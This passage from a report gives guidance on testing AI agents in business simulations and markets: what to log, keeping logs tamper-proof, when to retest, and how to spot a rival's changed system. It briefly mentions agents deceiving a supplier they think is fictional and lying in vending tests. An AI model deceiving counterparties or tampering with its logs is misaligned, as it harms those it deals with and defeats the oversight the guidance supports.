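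Business simulations need the same care. If a tester connects an agent to a working email account, the agent could deceive a real supplier that it believes is fictional.

### What to log and when to retest

A log should let an investigator reconstruct what the agent knew when it acted. Without this, nobody can tell a lie from a mistake, as the vending tests showed. The log should contain:

- the model version, prompt, reasoning setting and tools
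- everything in the context, including stored notes and rivals' prices
- each action and message, and any reasoning the system records
- the agent's forecast of the opponent's next move, and what the opponent did
- every change to the agent's memory
- every action that the software blocked or a person approved

The agent should not be able to edit or delete log entries. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a log of this kind, which linked every sanction to the rule and evidence behind it. Passwords should stay out of the log, because the intruder in one network trial found a new password in the monitoring system's records. A company should also expect that its logs may become evidence in court, particularly in California, where lawmakers lowered the standard for lawsuits so that more would reach the stage where each side must hand over documents.

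The operator should repeat the tests whenever something that affects the agent's conduct changes.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or reasoning setting | All of them |
| Many new notes in memory | False claims, and how easily others can cheat the agent |
| New tool or new kind of deal | Whether the software still enforces every limit |
| New method of attack | Defence against attackers that adapt |
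| A rival enters, leaves or changes its system | Prices, profits and reactions to a forced price cut |

Testers can use a standard set of games for an early comparison of a new model version with earlier versions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* offers 38 games, intended to be repeated with each new model to track how behaviour changes.

Rivals rarely announce that they have changed their systems, but a drop in the accuracy of the agent's forecasts can reveal it. Suppose the agent normally predicts 80% of a rival's moves correctly. The operator could start a retest whenever the agent gets 11 or fewer right in a batch of 20. This happens in 1% of batches if the rival has not changed, and in 75% if a new system has reduced the agent's accuracy to 50%.

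A rival's new system may also behave like the old one until provoked, just as tit-for-tat and constant cooperation look identical until someone defects. The operator therefore needs regular tests as well as alarms. For example, a seller can briefly cut the price of one product and compare the rival's reaction with its reaction to the last such cut.
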